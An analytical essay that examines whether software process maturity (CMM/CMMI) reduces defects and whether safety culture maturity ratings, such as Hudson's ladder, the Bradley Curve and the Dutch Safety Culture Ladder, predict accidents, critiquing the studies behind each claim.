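Counting defects treats a misspelled label and a system crash as equal, and most people who ask whether maturity prevents incidents care about the crash. A company could also cut its defect count mainly by removing the trivial ones. Something like this may have happened at Hewlett-Packard, where a long quality programme cut defect density to a sixth in nine years but reduced critical and serious defects only to two-fifths of their former level. (The second figure may be a simple count, in which case it would look worse if the company was shipping more code.)

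Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter start from that example in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, but they had reason to expect a better result from the CMM. According to earlier work by Jones, the most severe defects usually come from requirements and the next most severe from design, while minor ones come mostly from coding and documentation. The CMM emphasizes requirements and design, so it should remove severe defects faster than minor ones.

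They tested this on 7,545 defects from a large inventory system that one company developed for one customer over 20 years. Developers and the customer's testers found 6,190 of the defects before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 afterwards. "Severe" meant a crash or a serious failure of some function. Both companies reviewed each defect's severity under a documented procedure. Their review was important because the contract required the developer to fix severe defects quickly but let it put off minor ones.

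In appraisals by external teams, the developer rose from level 1 to level 3 over the first 12 years, fell to level 2 for a year, returned to level 3 and finished at level 5. Harter and colleagues estimated the probability that a given defect was severe, allowing for the software's size and complexity and the clarity of its requirements. The estimates for the lowest and highest levels were as follows.

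| Type of software | Severe share before acceptance, level 1 | Severe share before acceptance, level 5 | Severe share in use, level 1 | Severe share in use, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% | 53% | 80% | 26% |
| Less complex | 61% | 60% | 77% | 37% |
| More complex | 66% | 45% | 83% | 17% |
| Smaller | 58% | 61% | 79% | 33% |
| Larger | 69% | 44% | 81% | 20% |
| Clearer requirements | 64% | 47% | 78% | 24% |
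| Less clear requirements | 63% | 59% | 82% | 29% |

Before acceptance, higher maturity helped mainly with software that was large, complex or clearly specified. Small or simple projects gained almost nothing, perhaps because a few competent people can manage a simple program without much procedure. Projects with unclear requirements also gained little, which makes sense because a careful process won't help much if nobody has worked out what the software is for. After release, the share of defects that were severe fell steeply with higher maturity for every type of software.

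These are shares, so they don't directly show that there were fewer severe defects. A level 5 product could have a lower share simply because users reported more cosmetic flaws. But for defects in use, the total would have had to triple to cancel the fall from 80% to 26%, which seems unlikely, especially as the earlier studies found that the total goes down as maturity rises. Before acceptance, the share fell only from 64% to 53%, so a rise of about 20% in the total would have cancelled the fall.

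The finding for defects in use is also stronger because, even without adjustments, higher maturity went with a smaller share of severe defects, although the correlation was weak (−0.15). For defects found before acceptance, the raw correlation was practically zero (−0.01), and the effect appeared only when Harter and colleagues adjusted for the type of software and let the benefit of maturity vary with it. These adjustments may be right, because the company took on more complex work as it matured, which would hide a real benefit, but the pre-acceptance result depends on them.

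I would not take the 26% literally. It comes from a fitted curve, and there was less data to fit the upper end because at least half of the defects in use date from work at about level 2 or below. On the same curve, complex software at level 5 has a much smaller share of severe defects than simple software, which is hard to believe and suggests that the model's estimates are exaggerated at the extremes.

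The study is also smaller than its number of defects suggests. The defects came from perhaps 70 products, judging by the average number per product, and from one organisation whose level changed only a handful of times. Because the level mostly rose over the years, anything else that improved over those years could look like an effect of maturity. Harter and colleagues checked several alternatives, including the experience, turnover and size of the teams, and found no significant effect. Managers told them that the programming language had stayed the same and that teams had not reused code. The temporary fall to level 2 is also useful evidence, though limited because it happened only once. Steady progress would not explain a setback, and their chart shows the share of severe defects moving in the opposite direction to the level.

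Counting the papers by Harter and various colleagues as separate confirmations would be a mistake. The 1998 and 2000 studies, the one on severity, and a further paper by Harter and Slaughter on quality at different stages of a product's life all seem to describe the same division of the same company. If so, the 1998 and 2000 studies cover only the move from level 1 to level 3, and the group's evidence on level 5 comes from the last years of a single system.

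A separate study by Agrawal and Chari offers some support. They examined 37 projects at four organisations, all at level 5, and found that most factors that usually affect quality, effort and development time had less influence than earlier research would suggest. This resembles the finding that complexity does less harm in a mature organisation. But they studied no projects below level 5, so they could compare their results only with other people's studies.

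### A comparison that found little difference

In *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density*, Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012) compared the density of delivered defects in 61 projects, some developed under CMMI and some not. The difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

Shah and colleagues compared the levels with one another and found that projects at level 1 had significantly more defects for their size than projects at level 3. This is the only pair they single out. Five levels make ten possible pairs, so one significant result could be luck, although it is in the direction that proponents would predict. They concluded that process affects quality, but less than one might expect.

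Part of the disagreement with Motorola may come from how the projects were grouped. Projects at level 1 counted as CMMI projects, even though level 1 has no particular requirements, and their defects would have worsened the group's results. Some projects outside CMMI may also have been well run, since the sample included other structured methods and a team can review its code carefully without seeking an appraisal.

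Motorola's results may also depend on how it measured defects. It counted problems that escaped one phase of development and turned up in a later one. Suppose a level 2 company catches most of its mistakes in final testing and a level 5 company catches them in design reviews. The first will have far more in-process defects and much higher costs, yet both may deliver equally good software. Maturity would then save money without making much difference to customers. The severity results count against this explanation, because the largest effect in them was on defects that users found. So does the study in El Emam and Goldenson's review that found fewer delivered defects.

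Within one company, everyone counts defects and lines of code in roughly the same way, and El Emam and Goldenson point out that this consistency is usually possible only inside a single organisation. The variety of methods in Shah and colleagues' sample suggests that their projects came from several organisations, and differences in counting would make a real effect harder to see. With only 61 projects, they could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

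However, a relationship that is visible only within one company is not much use to a buyer choosing between companies. A firm that halves its defects by moving from level 2 to level 3 may still have more defects than a level 2 rival that had better engineers all along. The studies of single firms are better evidence that improving a company's practices reduces its defects, while the results from Shah and colleagues better show how much a rating reveals about an unfamiliar supplier. I think the two sets of results are compatible. Both suggest that level 3 is better than level 1. The evidence for going higher comes mostly from Motorola's unfinished projects and one inventory system.

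### The CMMI Institute's own figures

These independent studies all date from 2012 or earlier, and most concern the original CMM. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) is much larger, covering 24,246 appraisals between 2020 and 2025 in which organisations reported 83,379 business objectives. Its headline achievement rate of 92% combines the 88% of objectives that organisations had achieved with another 4% that were "soon to be achieved".

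The appraised units chose these objectives themselves and reported before-and-after results on a standard form. Appraisal teams then checked the reports, which gives some protection against invented numbers. But the success rate depends heavily on how ambitious the objectives were, and the institute gives no measure of that. A company that meets a goal of cutting defects by 5% counts the same as one that meets a goal of 50%.

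For defects, the size of the improvement is more informative than the success rate. Defect density was the most common target, making up nearly a fifth of all objectives, and it fell by an average of 22%, with a median of 18%. These figures are cautious in one respect, since they leave out the top tenth of reported improvements to limit the effect of extreme values. At one point the institute gives the average as about 28%, without explaining the difference.

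There is no comparison with similar organisations that had no appraisal. Software companies adopt new tools and learn from their mistakes whether or not anyone rates them, and some would have cut their defects by a fifth anyway. Companies also tend to set targets where they have recently done badly. If a team has an unusually bad year, makes defect density its objective and then has a normal year, it will report an improvement even if its work has not changed.

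The appraisal process may itself raise the success rate. Appraisal teams must confirm improvements in performance before awarding the highest levels. A unit that had not improved would have trouble getting a level 5 rating, so it would be less likely to be counted among the level 5 organisations in the data.

The institute also does not break the results down by level, so readers cannot tell whether organisations at level 5 have fewer defects than those at level 3. In 2025, 75% of appraisals were for level 3 and 24% for level 5, which would be plenty for a comparison. The institute presumably has the data to make one. Publishing defect densities by level, with the size and type of the software, would be more useful than publishing another success rate.

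The organisations also differ from those in the older studies. Motorola's division had 350 software engineers, while 72% of recent appraisals covered units of 50 people or fewer. El Emam and Goldenson found that the evidence for small organisations was weak. That evidence came from studies that used a different assessment standard and looked at results such as meeting budgets and satisfying requirements, so it doesn't establish whether higher CMMI maturity means fewer defects in small organisations. It is still a reason not to assume that Motorola's gains apply to a team of 30.

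There is even less data on accidents. Only 50 of the 83,379 objectives concerned safety, and about 21 of those were about the number of safety incidents.

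## The case that a more mature safety culture means fewer accidents

The software studies counted defects, not accidents. The best-known argument that maturity prevents accidents comes from the oil industry. In *Safety Culture*, a 1999 workshop paper, Hudson argued that safety improves as an organisation's culture matures. The argument is mostly that workers in a more mature company report problems more readily and managers act on them sooner, so fewer problems grow into accidents. This is plausible, and surveys of workers give it some support, but researchers have rarely compared accident rates at different maturity levels.

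### How bad news prevents accidents

Suppose a technician notices that a safety valve sticks. At a pathological company, the technician expects punishment and keeps quiet. At a reactive company, managers want data about failures only after something has failed. A calculative company has a procedure for reporting faults, so the valve is recorded in its statistics, but the technician hears little back and the repair may wait. Managers at a proactive company go out and ask what is wrong, and have the time and money to fix it before an accident. At a generative company, managers and workers share information so freely that the technician hardly needs a reporting procedure.

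Hudson thinks this depends on trust, because an accident or near miss can look like one person's fault. If managers blame the technician, the next one who finds a problem will keep quiet and the company will lose its warning. People in a generative company also keep looking for trouble when nothing has gone wrong for a long time, an attitude called "chronic unease". But managers often relax after a good run and drop the measures that produced it, so a rating that was right when it was given could be wrong a year later.

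A decision at Exxon Mobil shows bad news reaching the top of a company. According to Hudson's *Safety Culture and Leadership*, the company's drillers asked in 2007 to stop work on the Blackbeard West well, 2,000 feet short of their 32,000-foot target, because they thought drilling deeper was too dangerous. The geologists wanted to continue. The question went to the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, who chose to stop, although the well had already cost $170 million. The case illustrates the mechanism well, but nobody can know whether drilling the last 2,000 feet would have caused an accident.

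The 1999 paper includes a chart in which accidents fall as culture matures, but the chart illustrates the theory and contains no accident figures. Hearts and Minds is the set of training tools that Hudson and colleagues developed for Shell around the ladder. Hudson (2014), in a set of slides titled *The Human Factor*, asked whether the tools work and answered with a chart of the accident rate at one company, SIAEC, from January 2003 to October 2011. The company's equipment, workforce and management could also have changed over that period, and a speaker is unlikely to choose a failure as an example.

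### The Bradley Curve

The chemical company DuPont makes a similar claim, that injuries fall with each stage of its Bradley Curve, which dates from 1995. The four stages differ mainly in who takes responsibility for safety. According to DuPont, people at the reactive stage think accidents are mostly luck. At the dependent stage they follow other people's rules, at the independent stage they look after themselves, and at the interdependent stage they look after one another as well. The consultancy that now sells the curve, dss+, still describes injury rates as "approaching zero" at the final stage.

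In 2009 DuPont's consulting business analysed 427,000 survey responses from more than 1,800 plant sites in 64 industries and 41 countries. It reported a "direct correlation" between the strength of a site's safety culture and its injury rate. But DuPont does not give the size of the correlation in its description of the study, so it could be weak (−0.2, for example) or strong (−0.8).

DuPont may also have built its measure of culture to fit its injury data. According to an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2013), the company turned its clients' survey answers into an index called Relative Culture Strength and related it to the same clients' safety performance. *A Key Factor In Hazardous Processes* (Soczek, 2011), a talk by a DuPont consultant, describes the four-stage model as "calibrated against performance". If DuPont chose the questions or set the boundaries between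 stages to fit the injury rates it already had, some correlation in those data was guaranteed. A fair test would require finalizing the index before trying it on new sites.

DuPont included some of the "best" and "worst" performers, and a sample with many extreme cases usually produces a stronger correlation than a sample of ordinary sites. The sites also came from 64 industries, so DuPont would need to allow for how dangerous each industry is. A sawmill will probably have more injuries than an electronics plant even if the sawmill's managers listen better.

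DuPont's consultants can also point to individual clients. In *Implementing a Safety Management System to Achieve World-Class Safety Performance*, Hampel and Tully report that the incidence rate at Midwest Generation, which ran seven power plants, fell by 73% between 2007 and 2010 while DuPont was helping it build a safety management system. Hampel worked for DuPont, and Tully was Midwest Generation's head of health and safety. Chance is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall. However, companies tend to hire safety consultants after a bad period, so some of the improvement might have come without them.

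### Four gold mines

In *Examining the relationship between safety culture maturity and safety performance*, Stemn, Bofinger and colleagues (2019) surveyed 828 employees at four large gold mines in Ghana. The employees rated their own mine on 13 elements of safety culture, three about people and ten about systems, using five levels of maturity. The team then compared these ratings with each mine's accident incidence rate.

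As Hudson's theory predicts, the mines with lower incidence rates consistently had higher maturity scores. For most of the 13 elements, the correlation between score and incidence rate was strongly negative. The mines are all in one country and produce the same metal, so differences between industries can't explain this result.

The weakness is that there are only four mines to compare, although with 828 employees the average score for each should be fairly precise. Four mines can be ranked in 24 orders, so even if culture had no effect on accidents, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that ranking the mines by score and by safety gave the same order. The 13 elements add less evidence than they seem to, because workers who think well of their mine probably give it high scores on most of them.

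Other differences between the mines could also produce the pattern. A mine whose owner spends more overall, including on newer trucks and better pay, might have fewer accidents and more contented workers even if bad news travelled no faster there. Workers may also give their mine lower scores because it has recently had accidents.

Self-ratings have a further problem. In *Risk and profitability*, an online seminar, Hudson says that people rating their workplace on the ladder chose descriptions partly by what they would like it to be. The remedy was to ask them which description their organisation could reasonably match in 24 months. In *Safety Culture Stories*, Hudson and Hudson (2021) explain that comparing current and desired cultures let them correct for the overestimate. This problem affects the mines' levels more than their ranking. If workers at all four mines exaggerated by the same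 amount, the best mine would still come first, but a mine rated proactive might really be calculative.

Stemn and colleagues noted that there was little evidence linking maturity to actual safety performance. Few others have looked for such a link, and later work has not added much. *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, reviewed 17 studies published from 2021 onwards. Twelve introduced new or adapted maturity models, only two of which had been validated. The studies also often failed to evaluate whether interventions worked. One of them, *Creation of satisfactory safety culture by developing its key dimensions* (Tappura, Jääskeläinen and Pirhonen, 2022), analysed 289 responses from two Finnish industrial companies. Its outcome measure was employees' satisfaction with the safety culture, not the accident rate.

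### The Dutch Safety Culture Ladder

The Dutch Safety Culture Ladder should give a more reliable rating than a workforce's opinion of itself, because outside auditors check the rating. ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network, started the ladder, and the Dutch standards institute NEN now runs it. It uses Hudson's five steps but calls the third "calculating" and the fifth "progressive". Clients can use the ladder when they choose contractors.

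NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder certification scheme* (2023) requires a company to assess itself first. Two auditors then analyse the self-assessment, interview people at every level and watch them work. They may not rely on documents alone. They look at five themes, including leadership, learning and cooperation with other firms, and consider both whether the right conditions are in place and how people behave.

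The minimum number of interviews depends on the square root of the number of workers. For a company with 400 workers, the square root is 20, and the auditors must interview at least 0.6 × 20 = 12 managers and advisers and 1.2 × 20 = 24 operational workers. If the company has 25 projects under way, they must visit at least three. The whole audit takes at least 9 working days for step 2 and 18 for step 4, counting each auditor's days separately.

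From step 4 upwards, at least one project visit must be unannounced. The company knows the audit dates and lists its current projects, but the auditor chooses which one to visit and tells the company that same day. This makes it harder to prepare one model site for the auditors. The visit also partly addresses Hudson's objection that a worker's survey answers may not predict what that person does alone at three in the morning, because watching people work is better evidence of behaviour. However, few people behave exactly as usual in front of an auditor.

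A higher step on the ladder does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. NEN describes the ladder as a way to raise awareness and encourage improvement, and contrasts it with the Dutch safety checklist for contractors, which it calls primarily a programme for reducing accidents.

The main study of the ladder's effects did not answer that question either. Frans Geijlvoet, a safety expert at the electricity grid operator TenneT, Frank Guldenmund, a safety researcher at TU Delft, and another colleague conducted it for the ladder's Committee of Experts. According to NEN's *Study on impact SCL*, they interviewed safety managers and board members at 16 certified Dutch companies between December 2022 and March 2023. They mainly found that leaders had become more committed to safety and that companies had chosen safety measures that suited them better. The vast majority of companies said they would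 keep the ladder even if no customer required it.

Both researchers began as sceptics, which makes their favourable verdict more persuasive. But they described their study as one of "impact", not effectiveness, and NEN reports no accident figures from it. The interviews support the first part of Hudson's argument, that managers start paying more attention. They can't show that shop-floor workers now report faults, because the researchers did not interview any. Guldenmund wants a follow-up study to include these workers, since they often see safety differently from managers. Both researchers also want better and more consistent audits. If two auditors would place the same company on different steps, the steps will predict accidents less well, even if culture matters a great deal.

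### What surveys of workers add

There is far more evidence on safety climate. Researchers measure it by asking a company's workers how far they agree with statements such as "standards are enforced", rather than by placing the company on a maturity scale. They then compare the average answers with injury records.

Meta-analyses have pooled many of these studies. *The association between safety climate and noncombat injury events* (Socias-Morales, Haas and colleagues, 2023) cites four that identify safety climate as one of the strongest predictors of workplace safety: Christian and colleagues (2009), Beus and colleagues (2010), Clarke (2010) and Nahrgang and colleagues (2011). That ranking is relative, so safety climate could still be a weak predictor if the others are weak too. *Risk weighted safety culture profiling*, a paper for the oil industry, describes the correlations between survey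 scores and accident rates as "often very small".

Socias-Morales and colleagues linked 209,658 survey responses from 1,547 US Air Force squadrons to the squadrons' injury records for fiscal years 2014 to 2018. The records should include every on-duty injury that needed more than first aid. The average squadron had 144 workers and 15.8 recorded injuries over the period. The survey questions fell into five groups, with answers from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

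| Subject of the questions | Correlation with number of injuries | Same correlation, allowing for squadron size | Estimated difference in injuries per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and communication | −0.37 | about −0.10 | 60% fewer |
| Handling of errors | −0.39 | about −0.11 | 63% fewer |
| Priority given to safety | −0.31 | about −0.05 | 50% fewer |
| Deployment and official travel | −0.28 | about −0.05 | 64% fewer |
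| Adequate resources | −0.10 | about −0.06 | 13% fewer (could be chance) |

The second and fourth columns are the published results. The third follows from the correlations Socias-Morales and colleagues report between scores, injuries and squadron size.

A correlation of −0.37 is respectable in this kind of research, but it leaves a lot of room for error. Squaring it gives 0.14, so differences in the leadership score account for about 14% of the variation in injuries. Put another way, if you picked two squadrons at random and guessed that the one with the higher score had fewer injuries, you would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (This assumes that scores and injuries both follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true.)

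Much of even that correlation comes from squadron size. Large squadrons have more injuries because they have more people, and they also tend to have lower scores. Once we adjust for size, the correlation falls to about −0.10 and the guess is right only about 53% of the time.

The 60% figure also allows for squadron size but looks much more impressive, partly because it describes a difference of a whole point, which is very large for squadron averages. If two squadrons differed by 0.3 points, the same estimate would imply about 24% fewer injuries, which is still a worthwhile reduction. Another reason is that the statistical model treats size differently. It assumes that each additional worker raises injuries by about 0.7%, so it predicts about four times as many injuries in a squadron of 400 as in a squadron of 200, although twice as many would be a more natural expectation. If the model handles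 size badly, the estimated effect of climate may include some of the effect of size. The correlations in the third column are also crude, because a few squadrons with hundreds of injuries can strongly influence them. The direction of the relationship is therefore clearer than its strength.

The leadership and communication questions are the closest to Hudson's theory. They cover whether information flows well, whether people are willing to report hazards, and whether supervisors encourage them to do so without fear. But they also cover morale and whether leaders care about people's quality of life. Squadrons that scored well on these questions nearly always scored well on safety priorities too (the correlation was 0.91). The survey results therefore can't separate the effect of people reporting bad news faster from the effect of a squadron being generally well run.

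The questions about errors include whether the squadron reports all adverse incidents. If good scores only meant that squadrons reported more of their injuries, those squadrons should have had higher injury counts. They had lower counts, which favours the theory. If squadrons with a poor climate underreported their injuries, the real relationship would be stronger than the recorded one.

However, the analysis combined aircraft maintenance, operations and support staff without adjusting for how dangerous their work was. Maintenance crews might have both more injuries and lower opinions of their leaders than office staff. Commanders also chose whether to run the survey, so those who care most about safety may be overrepresented. And because the survey answers and injuries cover the same five years, many of the injuries may have happened before the survey. Socias-Morales and colleagues mention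 earlier US Navy research that found a similar survey could predict later injuries, which is closer to the evidence needed to use a rating as a forecast.

### From a survey score to a maturity level

An average score of 4 means that a squadron's members mostly gave favourable answers. It does not mean that the squadron has reached the fourth step of Hudson's ladder, proactive, which describes a particular way of dealing with risk. Hudson asks of such surveys, "What's a 3.8 mean on a five point scale?" The average is useful for comparing similar workplaces, but it does not show which practices a workplace has.

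Converting scores into levels would also discard information. Suppose level 4 started at an average score of 4.0. Squadrons scoring 4.1 and 4.9 would get the same level, even though the Air Force estimate for leadership implies that their injuries would differ by about 52%. Squadrons scoring 3.9 and 4.1 would get different levels for a difference of only about 17%.

Hudson also sees the levels as overlapping, and compares an organisation's position to a footprint. Most of its weight might be on the calculative step, with the heel still on reactive and the toes on proactive. Such a company could fairly call itself calculative, but its next accident may well start in the part that is still reactive.

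A correlation also doesn't show that safety culture matures in distinct steps. Injuries might fall smoothly as communication improves, with no sudden change when a company reaches the proactive level. CSRA, a construction safety research group at the University of Colorado, seems to draw a similar distinction. It recommends validated climate surveys as "predictive of performance" but advises companies not to try to measure safety culture all at once.

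### What a fair proponent can claim

Some proponents credit safety culture with improvements across a whole country. In *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs*, which covers UK injuries from 1986 to 2018, Cooper reports that injuries keeping people off work for more than three days (more than seven days from 2012) fell by about 66% after 1989/90. Cooper thinks the introduction of the idea of safety culture around 1990 helped to start the decline. But new safety laws and standards arrived in the same decades, and the 2012 change in the reporting threshold alone removed about 29,000 injuries from the count within a year. Cooper also used numbers of injuries rather than rates, because the employment figures were not comparable over the whole period. Deaths and serious injuries stayed at around 24,000 a year, so even on Cooper's reading the benefit was mostly in less serious injuries.

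A more defensible claim is that injuries tend to be somewhat less common where workers trust their leaders and feel able to report problems. If a site scores much lower than similar sites, its managers have good reason to find out why, whether or not culture turns out to be the cause. The mining study suggests that maturity ratings may reflect the same difference, but it covered only four mines, so it is weak evidence.

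A proponent can't yet claim that a company certified at step 4 of the Dutch ladder will have fewer accidents than one at step 3. NEN's scheme already requires an audit report that states the company's step, and follow-up audits in the next two years. If the auditors also recorded injuries and hours worked, NEN could test this by comparing later injury rates at different steps within the same industry.

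## The case that a high rating says little about the next accident

Critics of safety ratings point to organisations that had a serious accident soon after a favourable assessment. In two such cases, on a Norwegian oil platform and in a Dutch helicopter squadron, researchers compared the assessment with the accident investigation and found that the two described very different workplaces. Critics also object that few researchers have tested what the ladders measure, and that a site can have few injuries while its risk of a disaster grows. The two cases are good evidence that people can misjudge the weak points of their own workplace. One of the studies nearly claims that high ratings go with more accidents, but the cases are poor evidence for that.

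### A gas blowout after a good survey

On November 28, 2004, the crew of Snorre A, a platform in the Norwegian North Sea, lost control of a well. They had pulled out an extra length of casing, the steel pipe that lines a well, and the suction drew in gas from the reservoir, according to *Taking action after Snorre inquiry* (2005) by Equinor, then called Statoil. The gas escaped through a worn section of casing and came up from the seabed. A cloud of it surrounded the platform but did not ignite (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Helicopters took most people off, while about 35 stayed and eventually stopped the flow with drilling mud. The regulator, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, still used the incident for comparison in its *Investigation report Statoil Troll Songa Endurance*, about a later loss of well control.

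Workers on Snorre A had answered a safety culture survey in 2003, with favourable results. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared these results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout, and Goncalves Filho and Waterson call the two pictures of the platform's culture "dramatically different". The operator's own conclusions illustrate the contrast. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* reports that the operator's first inquiry blamed poor planning, a poor grasp of the risk and a failure to follow the company's governing documents. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) summarises a longer analysis, which found weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes. Antonsen came to doubt that such surveys can predict accidents.

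This was a survey of safety climate, in which workers answered on a five-point scale, so it did not assign the platform a maturity level. At least eleven months passed between the survey and the blowout, and some of the problems the investigators criticised could have developed in that time.

Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) later looked for the same pattern in climate scores from before three close calls on offshore installations, to see whether the scores would have given any warning. Only one installation scored below the industry average in the year before its close call. Scores had also changed so little over time that managers would probably not have acted on them. Kvalheim and colleagues call their results inconclusive, which is fair for three cases. But a manager who relied on the survey alone would have had no warning of at least two of the three close calls.

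### A helicopter and a light post

*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes a closer test. The survey used the stages of Hudson's ladder, and the accident happened within weeks.

They began with 129 indicators of safety culture from earlier research and condensed them into 28 items on nine subjects. Each item offered five descriptions of working life in random order, one for each stage from pathological to generative. Respondents chose the one most like their own squadron. For example, in one item about rules, the generative description was that crews can recognise when a rule does not fit the situation, and the pathological one was that nobody cares about rules as long as they don't get caught. Four other researchers sorted the descriptions to check that they ran from least to most mature. This design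 avoids Hudson's complaint about average scores such as 3.8, because every answer corresponds to a stage.

In September 2013, 31 of the squadron's 76 pilots and crew members returned the survey. In October, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing in to park after a training flight. The crew had judged that the spot a marshaller was pointing to was too close to another helicopter, and decided to park on the other side of that helicopter. The marshaller was annoyed and walked off, which annoyed the co-pilot, and the crew carried on without help. During a 270-degree turn, the co-pilot saw the post, thought it was far enough away and did not mention it. The pilot in command saw it too and taxied straight on for a while to keep away from the edge of the platform, without discussing this with the others. One of the loadmasters, who help the pilots keep a lookout,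 was watching a tent and some bystanders and never saw the post.

A separate committee investigated and listed 47 findings. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, who were not on the committee, matched 36 of them to seven of the survey's subjects and gave each a maturity level. The investigation produced nothing on the other two subjects, which were the example set by leaders and the use of rewards and punishment.

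| Subject | Most common answers in the survey | Findings of the investigation, by matched level |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Generative on three items (42% to 50%), proactive on one (48%) | One proactive, one calculative, one pathological |
| Mission against safety | Generative on two items (38% and 52%), proactive on one (45%) | Two calculative, one reactive |
| Awareness of one's own limits | Proactive on three items (55% to 74%), generative on one (73%) | Nine pathological, two generative |
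| Breaking rules | Generative on one item (63%), proactive on one (45%) | Six calculative |
| Freedom to decide | Generative on two items (42% and 87%), proactive on one (53%) | Eight generative, one proactive |
| Learning lessons | Pathological on one item (39%), proactive on one (44%) | One reactive |
| Causes of accidents | Generative on three items (41% to 65%), calculative on one (35%) | Two calculative, one reactive |

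The gap between the survey answers and the crew's conduct is very wide on awareness of limits. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said that watching one another for stress and fatigue was a regular part of the job. The crew had prepared well by bringing lunch and being rested, but nobody did anything when the co-pilot was irritated and several people were distracted while taxiing.

On openness, half of the respondents said that sharing mistakes was standard practice, and most of the rest said that the squadron actively encouraged it. Yet two people saw the post and neither mentioned it. Their silence does not necessarily show a lack of openness. The co-pilot kept quiet because the post did not seem dangerous, and an open person might have done the same. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues acknowledge that the report does not settle whether the crew lacked openness or just saw no need to speak.

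When asked about the balance between mission and safety, 52% said that safety was part of every aspect of their work. The investigators found that the crew had inspected the platform beforehand without writing down any risks and had never considered the light posts a danger.

### Did the survey predict the opposite?

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey had little predictive value, and that what value it had was inverse, because the causes of the accident were things it had rated as mature. Inverse prediction would mean that squadrons with higher ratings have more accidents. To test that, researchers would need several squadrons with different ratings and a record of their later accidents. This study covered one squadron and one accident, and a squadron with much lower ratings might have had more accidents that year.

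For most subjects in the table, the survey's ratings were too high, but a survey that overrates every organization equally can still rank them correctly. Only the results on freedom to decide fit the stronger claim. The survey and the investigation agreed that crews made their own decisions, and the investigators blamed some of those decisions for the accident. Even this is open to question, because the same freedom let the crew refuse a parking spot where they might have hit another helicopter.

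The comparison also depends heavily on how the team matched findings to levels. Some of the matches are hard to defend:

- Four of the six findings on rule-breaking only state what the rules are, for example that the air force has to comply with military aviation requirements. They contain no information about how this squadron treated rules.
- Several of the nine "pathological" findings on personal limits amount to saying that people were distracted, and one includes the remark that human attention is limited. In the survey, a pathological answer meant denying one's limits, for example by claiming to perform well when tired.
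- Each finding could count only once. The refusal of the cramped parking spot went under freedom to decide, so it did nothing for the crew's score on putting safety first, although it is an obvious example of that.

The team had outsiders check the order of the survey's descriptions but reports no such check on the matching. If a second group had matched the same 36 findings without knowing the survey results, we would know better how much of the gap is real.

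The 11 findings that matched none of the survey's questions include several about training, equipment and information from other organisations. For example, the pilot had flown fewer than 60 hours in command, the checklist for inspecting a platform was very general, flight training did not cover platforms with less than the normal separation, and the host nation's briefing left out the light posts. Any of these could have contributed as much to the accident as the co-pilot's mood. This counts against using such a survey as a forecast, though less dramatically than inverse prediction would, because a rating of culture, however accurate, covers only some of the causes of accidents.

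Another difficulty is that the investigators knew the outcome. Once a rotor has hit a post, not mentioning the post looks like a failure of communication, but nobody writes a report on the many days when a crew member silently and correctly judges that a post is far enough away. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues say they reduced the risk of hindsight bias by using every finding in the report, but that doesn't help if the findings are already biased. They also follow Antonsen in treating the investigation as the more accurate description, on the grounds that an organisation takes more care over an accident than over a routine survey. This is reasonable for facts but less convincing for judgements about culture, where investigators can be careless too. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that investigators who blame a poor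 safety culture may stop looking for causes too early.

Finally, the survey covered a whole squadron, while the investigation looked at one crew over a few minutes. A crew can communicate badly one afternoon even if its squadron is generally open.

The study is still useful. Respondents believed that crews in their squadron noticed and managed stress and distraction, but weeks later one crew did not. The survey results were generally good, yet when asked what happens after a safety report, 39% of respondents chose the description in which nothing changes, more than chose any other. The investigators then found that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. A manager who looked only at the squadron's overall stage would have missed the warning in the answer about safety reports, which was the most useful in the survey.

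Both Antonsen's case and this one relied on what workers wrote about themselves, so they are strongest as evidence against ratings produced that way. An assessor who interviews people and watches them work might have noticed more. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes an outside assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews gave different results, and the questionnaires alone proved insufficient. Auditors for the Dutch Safety Culture Ladder use both interviews and observation, but nobody seems to have compared one of their reports with a later accident investigation at the same company.

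### What researchers have checked

Researchers have rarely tested whether maturity models measure what they are supposed to, so the two unlucky assessments matter more than they otherwise would. Goncalves Filho and Waterson searched for work published between January 2000 and January 2017 that developed or used a maturity model of safety culture, and found 41 publications. Of these, 33 mainly built or adapted a model, four mainly applied an existing one, two tested validity and two tested reliability.

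Some of the model-builders did run checks of their own, but 18 of the 41 publications, or 44%, reported no check of either reliability or validity. Eleven tested reliability, for instance by calculating whether people gave consistent answers to related questions. For validity, Goncalves Filho and Waterson counted four types:

- content validity, which they took to include agreement with other measures, such as a staff survey (14 publications)
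- face validity, or whether employees think the model fits safety in their organisation (the same 14)
- convergent validity, or whether parts of the model that should be related are related (four)
- discriminant validity, or whether parts that should be unrelated are unrelated (two).

Only one publication reported all four along with reliability. A model could pass all of these tests without anyone counting accidents. The review did not check for predictive validity, so it doesn't show how many of the 41 publications compared ratings with later incidents. Probably few did, since the publications rarely made even the easier checks.

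An untested maturity model may still be accurate. The review covered only published work in English, and Goncalves Filho and Waterson suspect that many companies use maturity models without publishing the results. Some of those companies may have compared their ratings with their accident records. But if the comparisons had been impressive, the consultants who sell the models would have had a strong reason to publish them.

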